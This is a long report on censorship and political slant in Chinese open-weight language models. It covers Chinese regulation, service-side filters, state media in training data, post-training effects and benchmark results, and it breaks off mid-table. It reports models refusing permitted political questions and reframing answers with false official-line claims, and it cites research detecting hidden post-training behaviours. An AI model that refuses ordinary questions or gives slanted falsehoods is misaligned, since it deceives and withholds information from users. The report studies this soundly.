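# Reducing censorship and political bias in Chinese open-weight language models

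## What is the problem, and who can act on it?

Large language models are programs that answer questions and write text or computer code. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish many of the most widely used ones as open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and alter them. On subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, these models often decline to answer or give the government's stated position. Downloaded copies retain much of this behaviour. A provider is anyone who supplies such a model to users, whether that is the company that trained it or a firm abroad that built a product on it. Every provider can change some part of the behaviour.

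### One question, three replies

Qin Gang was China's foreign minister until July 2023, when the standing committee of the national legislature removed him without giving a public reason. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked Qwen, Alibaba's model, "Why was Qin Gang dismissed?" five times in simplified Chinese. Once, Qwen replied that Qin "was not dismissed from his post" and described a normal rotation of officials. This answer is a reframing, meaning that it responds to the question but gives the official line instead of a balanced account.

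Qwen's stock refusal, which the researchers got on other questions, reads in translation "Sorry, I am unable to assist with this request." The user learns nothing from it, but can at least see that something is missing. Someone who reads the reframing without knowing the case gets no such warning.

A balanced answer would report the removal and the lack of an official explanation, attribute the claims of an extramarital affair to press reports, and add that Beijing has not confirmed them. Qwen's other four replies came closer to this, but the one that Ablove and colleagues reproduce attributes the "lifestyle issues" explanation to an official announcement that gave no explanation. A reply can therefore avoid repeating the government's position and still be wrong, and a provider that only counts refusals would score this one as a success.

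In this report, "censorship" means withholding or falsifying information because a government requires it, whether by refusing to answer, omitting facts or inventing them. "Slant" covers both censorship and bias towards the official line.

### Where political behaviour can enter

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes open weights as free to download, use and modify, so that people can run the model outside the developer's own app or API (the interface through which other software sends it requests). Licences have also become less restrictive. Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, both from 2025, carry standard software licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution. But developers seldom publish the training data or code, so outsiders who modify a model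 usually cannot inspect what it was trained on or how.

Censorship and political bias can enter a model at two stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. It can pick up bias from these documents, because Chinese-language text from a censored internet will include a lot of state media and little frank discussion of June 1989. In post-training, the developer uses example replies and ratings of the model's output to teach it how to answer and what to decline. A company can include refusals and official-line answers among the examples, or rate them highly. Comparisons between models suggest that much of the slant comes from this stage.

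Post-training teaches a model new habits of avoidance by adjusting the same weights that hold its knowledge and skills, so there is no separate component for a provider to delete. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists as a misconception the idea that post-training is a muzzle on a neutral model underneath.

Other influences come from outside the weights and apply only when the model is in use. A system prompt gives the model instructions before the user's first message. A search tool may fetch web pages, and the choice of pages affects the answer. A service filter, which is separate software, can block the question or the answer.

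### Four kinds of provider

Different parties control these points. The original developer chooses the training data and does the post-training. A host runs the published weights on its own servers and sells access to the model. A modifier changes the weights, usually by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), and publishes the result. An application builder puts a model inside a product, such as a customer-service assistant.

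| Provider | What it can change | What stays out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training data, post-training, and the system prompt and filters of its own service | Copies that others have already downloaded |
| Host | Which version it offers, default system prompt, filters, and the model's internal activity while it runs | The original training, and what customers build on top |
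| Modifier | The weights, through fine-tuning or direct edits | The original pretraining, and how others deploy the result |
| Application builder | Choice of model, system prompt, documents it supplies, checks on answers | The weights, if it rents access from a host |

One company can hold several of these roles. A bank that downloads Qwen and runs it on its own machines for its own staff is both host and application builder, and if it fine-tunes the model, it is also a modifier. A small firm that rents access through an API has only the role in the last row of the table.

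### What Chinese law asks of developers

The original developer has the most control over the slant but the least freedom to reduce it, mainly because of a July 2023 regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services.

Article 4's content rules require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them from generating content that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. It also bans obscenity, false information, and the promotion of terrorism and ethnic hatred, so political controls and ordinary safety rules appear in the same list. The article doesn't name any events or people, so developers have to work out for themselves which answers about Taiwan or Xinjiang would count as undermining unity. That gives them a reason to have their models avoid answering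 when in doubt.

Article 17 also requires a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, in practice before it opens to the public. The filing procedure predates the chatbots and comes from March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules, describes the 2022 rules as covering news feeds, short-video recommendations and search ranking.

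The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes running totals of filed and registered generative AI services. Its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026), reports that 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had gone through a lighter local registration, open to products that call a model someone else has already filed. Products already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. Ablove and colleagues cite reports of early enforcement in July 2023, when authorities ordered two sites to stop operating because they offered generative AI without meeting the legal requirements.

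Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't cover companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. An American host of Qwen, or a European company that fine-tunes it for European customers, therefore has no duty under the Measures to preserve its political slant. Arguably Alibaba itself could post-train a separate version for foreign users, but it would have to pay for and maintain two versions, and as a Chinese company it would still be subject to China's other laws on content and security.

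### The filter outside the model

Training alone does not give a developer the reliability that Article 4 requires, because a model's answers vary from run to run. As a small example, Qwen's answers on Qin Gang included one reframing in five runs. Chinese companies therefore add filters to their services. Ablove and colleagues describe how these filters work in some detail in a study presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

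Between 9 and 16 March 2025, the researchers tested five chat services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi, and Qwen. They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions likely to trigger censorship, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. An automated browser typed every question into a fresh chat, five times per service, while the researchers decrypted the traffic between browser and server to compare what the server sent with what appeared on screen.

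All five services blocked both questions and answers. The question filter acts before the model writes anything, and DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao each blocked the same questions in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts, as well as a question about "May 35th", a way of writing 4 June that avoids the date. The answer filter checks the text as the model produces it and interrupts when something objectionable appears. It was erratic, and of the 349 queries it blocked at least once, it blocked only 29 in every run. This would make sense if the trigger is a name or phrase that the model only sometimes includes. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also stopped some conversations after the web search had returned its results but before the answer began.

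The services differed widely, even though the companies are subject to the same rules. Out of 240 queries (80 questions in three language versions), Baidu-Chat blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. The researchers chose the questions to provoke blocking, so the counts don't measure how often the services block ordinary queries. The counts also exclude refusals written by the model itself, and Doubao produced some of those, so its low count doesn't mean it answers frankly.

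The filters also leak text to the user's machine before blocking it. When asked in English who leads China, Qwen wrote an answer naming Xi Jinping, and the server sent it to the browser before a content warning replaced it on the screen. The answers that DeepSeek and Qwen cut off were on average nearly as long as their complete ones, so almost all the text had already reached the user's machine. When a block came after the search stage, the links had arrived too. Search results included Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, which China's national firewall blocks. These leaks are useful evidence about the models because they show text that the model produced and only the filter withheld.

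The filters worked the same way for users abroad when the researchers tested the services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025, a few weeks before the main measurements. Article 2 may leave some room to treat foreign users differently, but these companies were not using it on their own sites. The companies update their services often, so the exact counts are probably more out of date than the general layout of the filtering.

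### What changes when the weights run elsewhere

A service filter is software on the developer's servers, so it isn't included when someone downloads the model's weights. Ablove and colleagues note that the blocking they measured is absent from the open versions of the models. A host in another country therefore has no filter to remove. The download also excludes the developer's own search tool and any private system prompt used on its website.

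A downloaded model keeps everything that training put into its weights. During the tests, DeepSeek gave the same refusal 36 times, to questions such as what happened during the Great Leap Forward, and the traffic showed no sign of a filter. The researchers attribute these refusals to the model's training, and if they are right, a downloaded copy would be liable to produce them too. The Qin Gang reframing belongs in the same category.

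More recent measurements of Qwen show similar results. The company Interpretic AI asked Qwen3.8-27B political questions in Chinese, measured how often the replies were censored, and published a modified version without the censorship at the end of October 2026. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, explains that the result concerns people who run the model on their own computers as much as those who use it through a service. Interpretic AI both measured the problem and publishes the remedy, and the article found no outside replication as of 1 November.

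The developer's website is therefore a poor place to test a model that one plans to run oneself. When DeepSeek's filter blocks a question, the website shows no warning and the result looks just like a refusal by the model. Ablove and colleagues had to examine the network traffic to tell the two apart. A tester could wrongly attribute the filter's block to the weights, or miss reframing that the model would have written if the filter had let the question through. A provider has to test the weights in the setting where it will use them.

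### How widely people use these models

In October 2026 CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* put Qwen's downloads at more than 3 billion and named Airbnb and Uber among its American corporate users. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) gave the 3 billion as the total for the past six months and compared it with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But the Google and Meta figures cover only Hugging Face, the main public library for open models. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade-promotion council, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. It puts Qwen's 2026 downloads on Hugging Face at about 2.045 billion, which is still nearly five times Google's figure and nine times Meta's.

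*The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models by region, found that Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026.

Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and one download can serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that there is no central source of data on where open models run. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, is a closer measure. Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* reports that in the week of 3–9 August 2026 Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion of the 69 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) processed there, or almost half. That figure is for Chinese models in general and may include some whose weights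 are not public.

Many developers also modify Chinese open-weight models. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 on its platform, 2.6 times the number derived from Meta's models, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026.

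## Where does the slant come from?

The slant in a downloaded model could come from pretraining on text that the Chinese government wrote or censored, or from what the developer taught in post-training. Both seem to happen, but they call for different remedies.

Developers could reduce slant that comes from pretraining text by filtering the training data, which means using software to flag unwanted documents before pretraining and training on the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes such a system for keeping knowledge about biological weapons out of open-weight models. A keyword search picks out suspicious documents, and a small classifier model decides which of them to remove. The classifier needed less than 1% as much computing as the training itself. Filtering the pretraining text has no effect on the example replies and ratings that the developer uses afterwards.

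### State media in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues did the most thorough work on the pretraining route in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Then they looked for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese web documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying.

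More than 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, about 41 times the number that come from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was much higher among documents that mention China's leaders and political institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The wording had spread to the rest of the web, which makes it hard to filter by web address. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted pages by address in a different public dataset, FineWeb-2, and found that state media sites supplied 0.2% of the Chinese-language pages. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but a developer that blocked every state media site would probably still train on most of the copied text.

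Li and colleagues also found that, in English-language data, the share of state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They count public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media. The recent jump happened mostly because independent outlets blocked the crawlers that collect web text. State media of all kinds still made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, and these outlets belong to many governments besides China's.

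Finding state text in a dataset doesn't show that it changes a model's answers, so Waight and colleagues tested this directly. They took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary web text. All versions then received the same instruction-following training in English. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version without the extra pretraining.

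After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the comparison model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China "is a democratic country".

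The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it also appeared in English and in languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese. The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in normal training, because the state text came last and later material tends to have a stronger effect. The researchers present a plausible mechanism and don't claim to know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

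### What American models pick up

OpenAI and Anthropic have no legal duty to teach their models the official line, so their models help show how training text can affect a model without a Chinese developer's post-training. Waight and colleagues gave several of these models the opening words of phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. This suggests that their training data included such text.

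The researchers then asked the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and translated the answers so that a judge couldn't tell which language the prompt was in. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answers. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions. With a language model as judge, the rate for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users produced the same pattern.

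The slant might arise because Chinese-language text is more patriotic, with or without state control. A comparison of 37 other countries makes it less likely that this fully explains the slant. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the country's own language. This is still a correlation, and Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

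Censorship also changes the training data by deleting material. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt call what is left "sanitized content". They searched Common Crawl, a web archive used to build many training datasets, for 326 sites that follow Chinese information controls and found pages from 325.

To look for an effect on models, the researchers compared answers in the two Chinese scripts. People in mainland China mostly write simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly write traditional ones, but the same sentence can be written in either script without changing its meaning. The researchers asked seven Western models to "tell me about" more than 1,100 subjects, including censored keywords and detained dissidents, and used 491 random nouns as a control. When asked about the Uyghurs, for example, ChatGPT mentioned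 "some tense relations" with Han people in simplified characters, but described surveillance, camps and genocide in traditional characters.

Every model showed a difference on at least one measure, but the results are less consistent than the example. A classifier trained to recognise censored text flagged simplified answers more often than traditional ones from GPT-4o, both Gemini models and Llama. For the two Claude models, it flagged many traditional answers and almost no simplified ones. In total, the models refused more often in traditional characters (9,835 times against 7,850), the opposite of what one would expect if censored text made them avoid subjects. Some models also differed on the random nouns. The study is decent evidence that the script matters, but weaker evidence that censorship is the reason.

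Training text alone can slant a model, but probably not as much as the Chinese models are slanted. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the questions, in English as well as in Chinese. DeepSeek may well have been trained on more Chinese text than GPT-4o, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the text.

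### 145 questions for nine models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tried to narrow down the causes. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They put each question to nine models in 100 separate conversations, in random order. Four of the models were Chinese and five were American, and all dated from 2023 to early 2025.

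A reply counted as a refusal if it was short and contained one of the stock phrases that human readers had identified. It counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to identify her as a journalist and mention her arrest. The table gives the rates for questions in Chinese.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China, 2023) | 60% | 8% |
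| DeepSeek (China, 2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China, 2023) | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM (China, 2023) | 10% | 9% |
| GPT-4 (US, 2023) | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 (US, 2023) | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o (US, 2025) | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 2, two versions (US, 2023) | 1–3% | not compared |

The difference in refusals is large, but the difference in accuracy comes almost entirely from DeepSeek and Ernie Bot. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were about as accurate as the GPT models, though BaiChuan may have avoided errors by refusing so much. If both percentages are shares of all replies, DeepSeek failed to give a usable answer more than half the time.

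Some of the inaccurate replies disputed the question, others left out the main point, and a few were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even when refusals were excluded.

Censored training text is unlikely to explain all of this. Pan and Xu reasoned that if it did, a model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English, because Chinese censorship affects English text less. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap between languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

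Chinese models might also refuse more because their technology is weaker or their customers want something different. To test this, the researchers picked out 30 less sensitive questions on subjects that Chinese sources discuss openly, such as Deng Xiaoping, the Charity Law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. A generally weak or cautious model would have done badly on them too.

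This comparison is weaker evidence about training text, because censors delete most on the subjects where a developer would also teach refusals. In their supplement, Pan and Xu report that the Chinese models refused most on democratic movements such as the Tiananmen protests, and seldom on China's leaders and policies. Either censored training text or taught refusals would produce that pattern. The language comparison is better evidence for post-training, though it isn't conclusive either, since training Llama on more Chinese text also shifted its answers in English.

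The timing of the rules also hints that they contribute to the slant. The tested version of ChatGLM came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But ChatGLM also had academic origins, which may explain the difference just as well.

Pan and Xu say that their study is observational and doesn't prove that regulation caused the censorship. They also questioned the models through APIs, where a developer can run a filter, so some refusals may not have come from the weights.

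Models built outside China also refuse some requests about Chinese politics. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Ten commercial models, nearly all of them American, refused 34% of requests for political criticism in countries that restrict speech and 14% in freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Ordinary caution about breaking local laws can evidently produce refusals that look a lot like censorship.

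### Signs of deliberate teaching

There is some direct evidence that Chinese developers shape political answers on purpose. Pan and Xu quote the internet regulator's report on a campaign from April to July 2025. According to the regulator, BaiChuan "stopped using questionable data sources" and set strict standards for collecting web pages, while other companies improved their blocking of political and pornographic content. Some Chinese developers therefore already filter their training data, but they do it to suit the regulator.

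*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that intervening in post-training takes far less computing than pretraining, and that a developer who trains a model to follow written guidelines can change its behaviour by rewriting them. The paper's example is a chatbot plan that the regulator revealed in May 2024, with guidelines that drew on Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

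The tests that developers choose to report are a weaker sign. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, found in 2025 that DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish their models' scores on two Chinese exams with sections on Party ideology. The expected answer to one question is that Hong Kong's autonomy comes only from "Central Government authorization." But a model can give the expected answer on an exam without promoting that view elsewhere. ChatGPT scored higher on the ideology sections than a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

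### Qwen before and after post-training

Comparing two versions of the same model is a cleaner way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Alibaba publishes some Qwen models both as a base model, which has only been pretrained, and as an instruct model, which has also been post-trained. The two share the same pretraining text, so a difference between them points to post-training.

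Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compared the activations of the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. Post-training changes them everywhere, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's would show differences on every subject. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the base model on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts until its activations resembled those of the instruct model. The two should then differ mainly on subjects where post-training did something that the ordinary prompts couldn't reveal.

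They then ran both models on 518 groups of ten prompts, covering many everyday subjects. The group on politically sensitive Chinese topics showed the biggest remaining difference, between four and five standard deviations above the level for ordinary prompts, depending on how they measured distance. When they repeated the procedure on the base and instruct versions of Llama 2, the difference for the China group was below average. Teaching a model to follow instructions doesn't normally have this effect, so something in Qwen's own post-training probably caused it.

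This is the most specific evidence about the weights, but it is limited. The signal was much weaker than in models with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour, and weaker still for DeepSeek's 7B model, at less than two standard deviations. All the models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and a language model wrote the test prompts and judged which groups were relevant. Haselhorst and colleagues also say that the comparison can't show intent, because it doesn't distinguish a planted behaviour from a side effect of post-training.

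The test shows that Qwen processes these questions differently after post-training, but not whether its answers became more slanted. It would also miss any slant the base model picked up from the pretraining text, because both versions would share it.

### What filtering can and cannot do

To benefit from filtering, a provider that downloads a finished model would have to repeat the pretraining on a cleaned dataset. It doesn't have the original documents and usually has far too little computing power. A firm that had both would end up with a new model rather than a corrected Qwen. Removing the influence of particular documents from a finished model is also hard to do without damaging the model, as Waight and colleagues note.

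Ahmed and colleagues recommend that developers clean censored content out of their training data. The original developer could do this, and so could a company elsewhere that trains a model from scratch. Filtering might well make a model less likely to repeat state phrasing, but the model would still learn official-line answers if the developer used them in post-training. Text missing from the training data can't be the main reason for many refusals, because models often still know the facts they withhold, as Frank (2026) found in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*.

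Filters are also imprecise. *DETER* (2026) reports on one that removes medical documents, a common stand-in for dangerous knowledge in this kind of research. When set to catch 99% of them, the filter had a precision of 0.45, so more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical. At the setting that best balanced wrong removals against misses, it missed 15% of the medical documents. Even a few missed documents can teach a model much of the subject.

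State wording would probably be harder to filter out than medical text, since ordinary websites copy it and foreign newspapers quote it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) shows that models can learn from short passages inside longer documents. Removing every document that contains such a passage also removes the harmless text around it. Large models may not need filtering for general quality, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that a big enough model, trained for long enough, does better on less filtered data. None of these experiments dealt with political slant, so they only suggest what a developer filtering for it would run into.

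More fundamentally, a filter would remove much of the text a model needs to give good answers. To report the official line and attribute it to the government, a model needs training text that contains it. State media also report who took office and what new laws say, and they carry a lot of football and weather coverage. A filter also cannot restore an account of a protest that censors deleted years before anyone collected the data.

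Adding text may be more promising than removing it. In the Llama experiment, 6,400 articles were enough to move a finished model towards Beijing's positions, at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. Waight and colleagues didn't try the reverse, but someone with the weights and a good set of documents could.

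## How is the slant measured, and how large is it now?

Reducing the slant requires measuring it before and after, and whether an attempt appears to succeed can depend on the measure used. In one test from September 2026, six Chinese models gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of politically sensitive questions. Other recent tests produced much smaller figures for the problem, mostly because they counted different things.

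### Four ways to score an answer

In most tests, researchers write a list of sensitive questions, ask the model each one, and sort the replies. A judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) now usually does the sorting, and the grading criteria vary between tests.

The refusal rate is the share of replies that decline to address the question. Agreement with the official line is the share of replies that present the Chinese government's position as simply correct. An accuracy test checks whether the facts in a reply are true, and sometimes whether the reply includes the important ones. A balance test is the most demanding because a reply passes only if it gives the main facts and identifies who holds which view on disputed points. Refusals, evasions and official-line answers all fail.

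Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions about Chinese politics. The model refuses 5, repeats the official line on 60 and gives a balanced answer to 35. The measured slant is 5% if the test counts refusals, 60% if it counts agreement with the official line, and 65% if it counts every response that isn't balanced. If 20 of the 60 official-line answers contain a false statement and the other 40 only leave out what the government dislikes, a test that counts false statements gives 20%.

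Suppose an earlier version of the model refused 40 questions and repeated the official line on 25 others. A developer that tracks only refusals would report a big improvement, from 40% to 5%, although users get the same number of balanced answers as before.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested the accuracy of five Chinese models on ten false claims that pro-China and state media sources spread between January and July 2025. One was that Taiwan's president has a mainland Chinese identity card. In English, the models repeated the claims 40% of the time and gave a non-answer another 20% of the time. An advantage of this method is that the judge doesn't have to decide what a balanced account would be. But ten claims is a tiny sample, and the models may do much better on ordinary questions.

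### Two tests from autumn 2026

The range of 17% to 41% comes from *Training on the Party Line*, which the German company Aleph Alpha published on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech article about the test, it used 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, Taiwan's status, Xinjiang and internet censorship. The six Chinese models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Aleph Alpha's grading system classified each reply as balanced, a repetition of the Party's position, an evasion or a refusal.

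For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave a balanced answer 70% of the time, and Mistral Small, a French model, did so 92% of the time. Claude's 30% failure rate suggests that some failures come from difficult questions or strict grading. Even so, the best Chinese model was 29 percentage points behind Claude. The Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China.

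Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies and tries to set itself apart from Chinese competitors, so it gains if buyers distrust Chinese models. But it published its method and sample answers, which lets others check the grading.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models. Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions about China in five language versions. Some questions asked for facts, some for opinions, and some for judgments about how things should be.

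Vals AI counts a reply as having a "pro-China lean" if it agrees with official positions and narratives, describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic point of view, or sides with government authority on a normative question. Scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most), and mixed answers count as zero.

The main chart appears to list the models from most to least pro-China. DeepSeek R1, from 2025, comes first, followed by five newer Chinese models: Qwen3.8 Max, Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Grok 4.7 and three GPT-6 models are at the other end. The middle is more mixed, with South Korea's Solar Pro 4 above four Chinese models, one of which, MiMo V2.6 Pro, is below Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model's country of origin is a decent guide to its slant, but a provider choosing between two models would do better to compare those models'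 results.

Some Chinese models also gave openly critical answers. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and said the violations were "extensively documented" by the United Nations, journalists and others. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated official narratives.

A model's score can change a lot depending on how refusals are counted. Vals AI's chart lets readers count a refusal as neutral (0), count it as fully pro-China (+1), or leave it out. If the score is a simple average, a hypothetical model that refuses 60 of 100 questions, gives 30 pro-China answers and gives 10 critical ones would score 0.2 with refusals as neutral, 0.8 with refusals as pro-China, and 0.5 without them. This matters most for DeepSeek, whose latest model often refuses political questions, according to Ozerov. Other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse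 the official position instead.

### The US government's scores

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, checks each answer against a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points. Its score is the percentage of those points the model agrees with, averaged over all the questions. A score of 25% could mean that every answer agrees with a quarter of the talking points, or that a quarter of the answers agree with all of them and the rest agree with none. The score can't be compared directly with Aleph Alpha's percentages, which count whole answers.

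CAISI published its first results on DeepSeek in September 2025. The test had 190 open questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

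The most recent political scores are for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI reported the next month that the model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese roughly matched that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, so Kimi's scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek V3.1.

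Several stronger Chinese models have come out since, but CAISI's evaluations of them don't give a political score. Its May 2026 page on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, covers capability, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology.

In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary about this gap. Khanna (2026) cites press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, and points out that the administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for both. The plan asks CAISI to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate", which gives it considerable discretion. For now, the figures for current models come mainly from companies and academics.

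### The language of the question

Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost four times as high in Chinese as in English, and Vals AI found a similar pattern in newer models. Most of the models it tested, including American ones, answered more favourably about China when asked in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. Waight and colleagues had already found this effect in American models, but in Vals AI's test the gap was much larger for Chinese models. Questions in simplified characters also drew slightly more pro-China answers than questions in traditional characters.

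In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) looked for the same effect in writing tasks. They asked four models to write letters, reports, story plots and other texts on 60 political issues, half about China and half about the United States. A judge model rated each text on a five-point scale from entirely positive to entirely negative. The table shows the share of texts on China-related issues that were entirely positive.

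| Model | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 (China) | 6.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 7.0% | 16.7% |

In English, Qwen3 wrote one-sided praise about as rarely as the American models did, so a company that tested it only in English could easily have concluded that it had no significant slant. Across all 60 issues, the language of the prompt made slightly more difference than the developer's country. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are more useful for showing the pattern than for estimating the current size of the gap.

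Two other tests found almost no language effect. The five Chinese models that NewsGuard tested behaved nearly identically in English and Mandarin. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, given more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, answered almost the same way in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. This may be because a finished chatbot can have filters and a system prompt that work alike in every language. Both tests were also much smaller than those of Vals AI and Lim and Röttger, so it seems safer to assume that Chinese prompts bring out more slant, and to test in every language that users will write in.

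### From refusal to reframing

The best evidence that the slant has changed form comes from models that accept pictures as well as text. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models, seven of them Chinese, using 200 images on subjects such as Hong Kong, Xinjiang and the 1989 protests. In some trials the models were asked to describe a picture, and in others to introduce a person or event from the name alone. They gave 21,708 replies, half in Chinese and half in English.

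Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, graded every reply. They recorded refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", which is close to what this report calls reframing. Claude's grading gave the following results for four successive Qwen models.

| Model | Release | Refused | Reframed |
|---|---|---|---|
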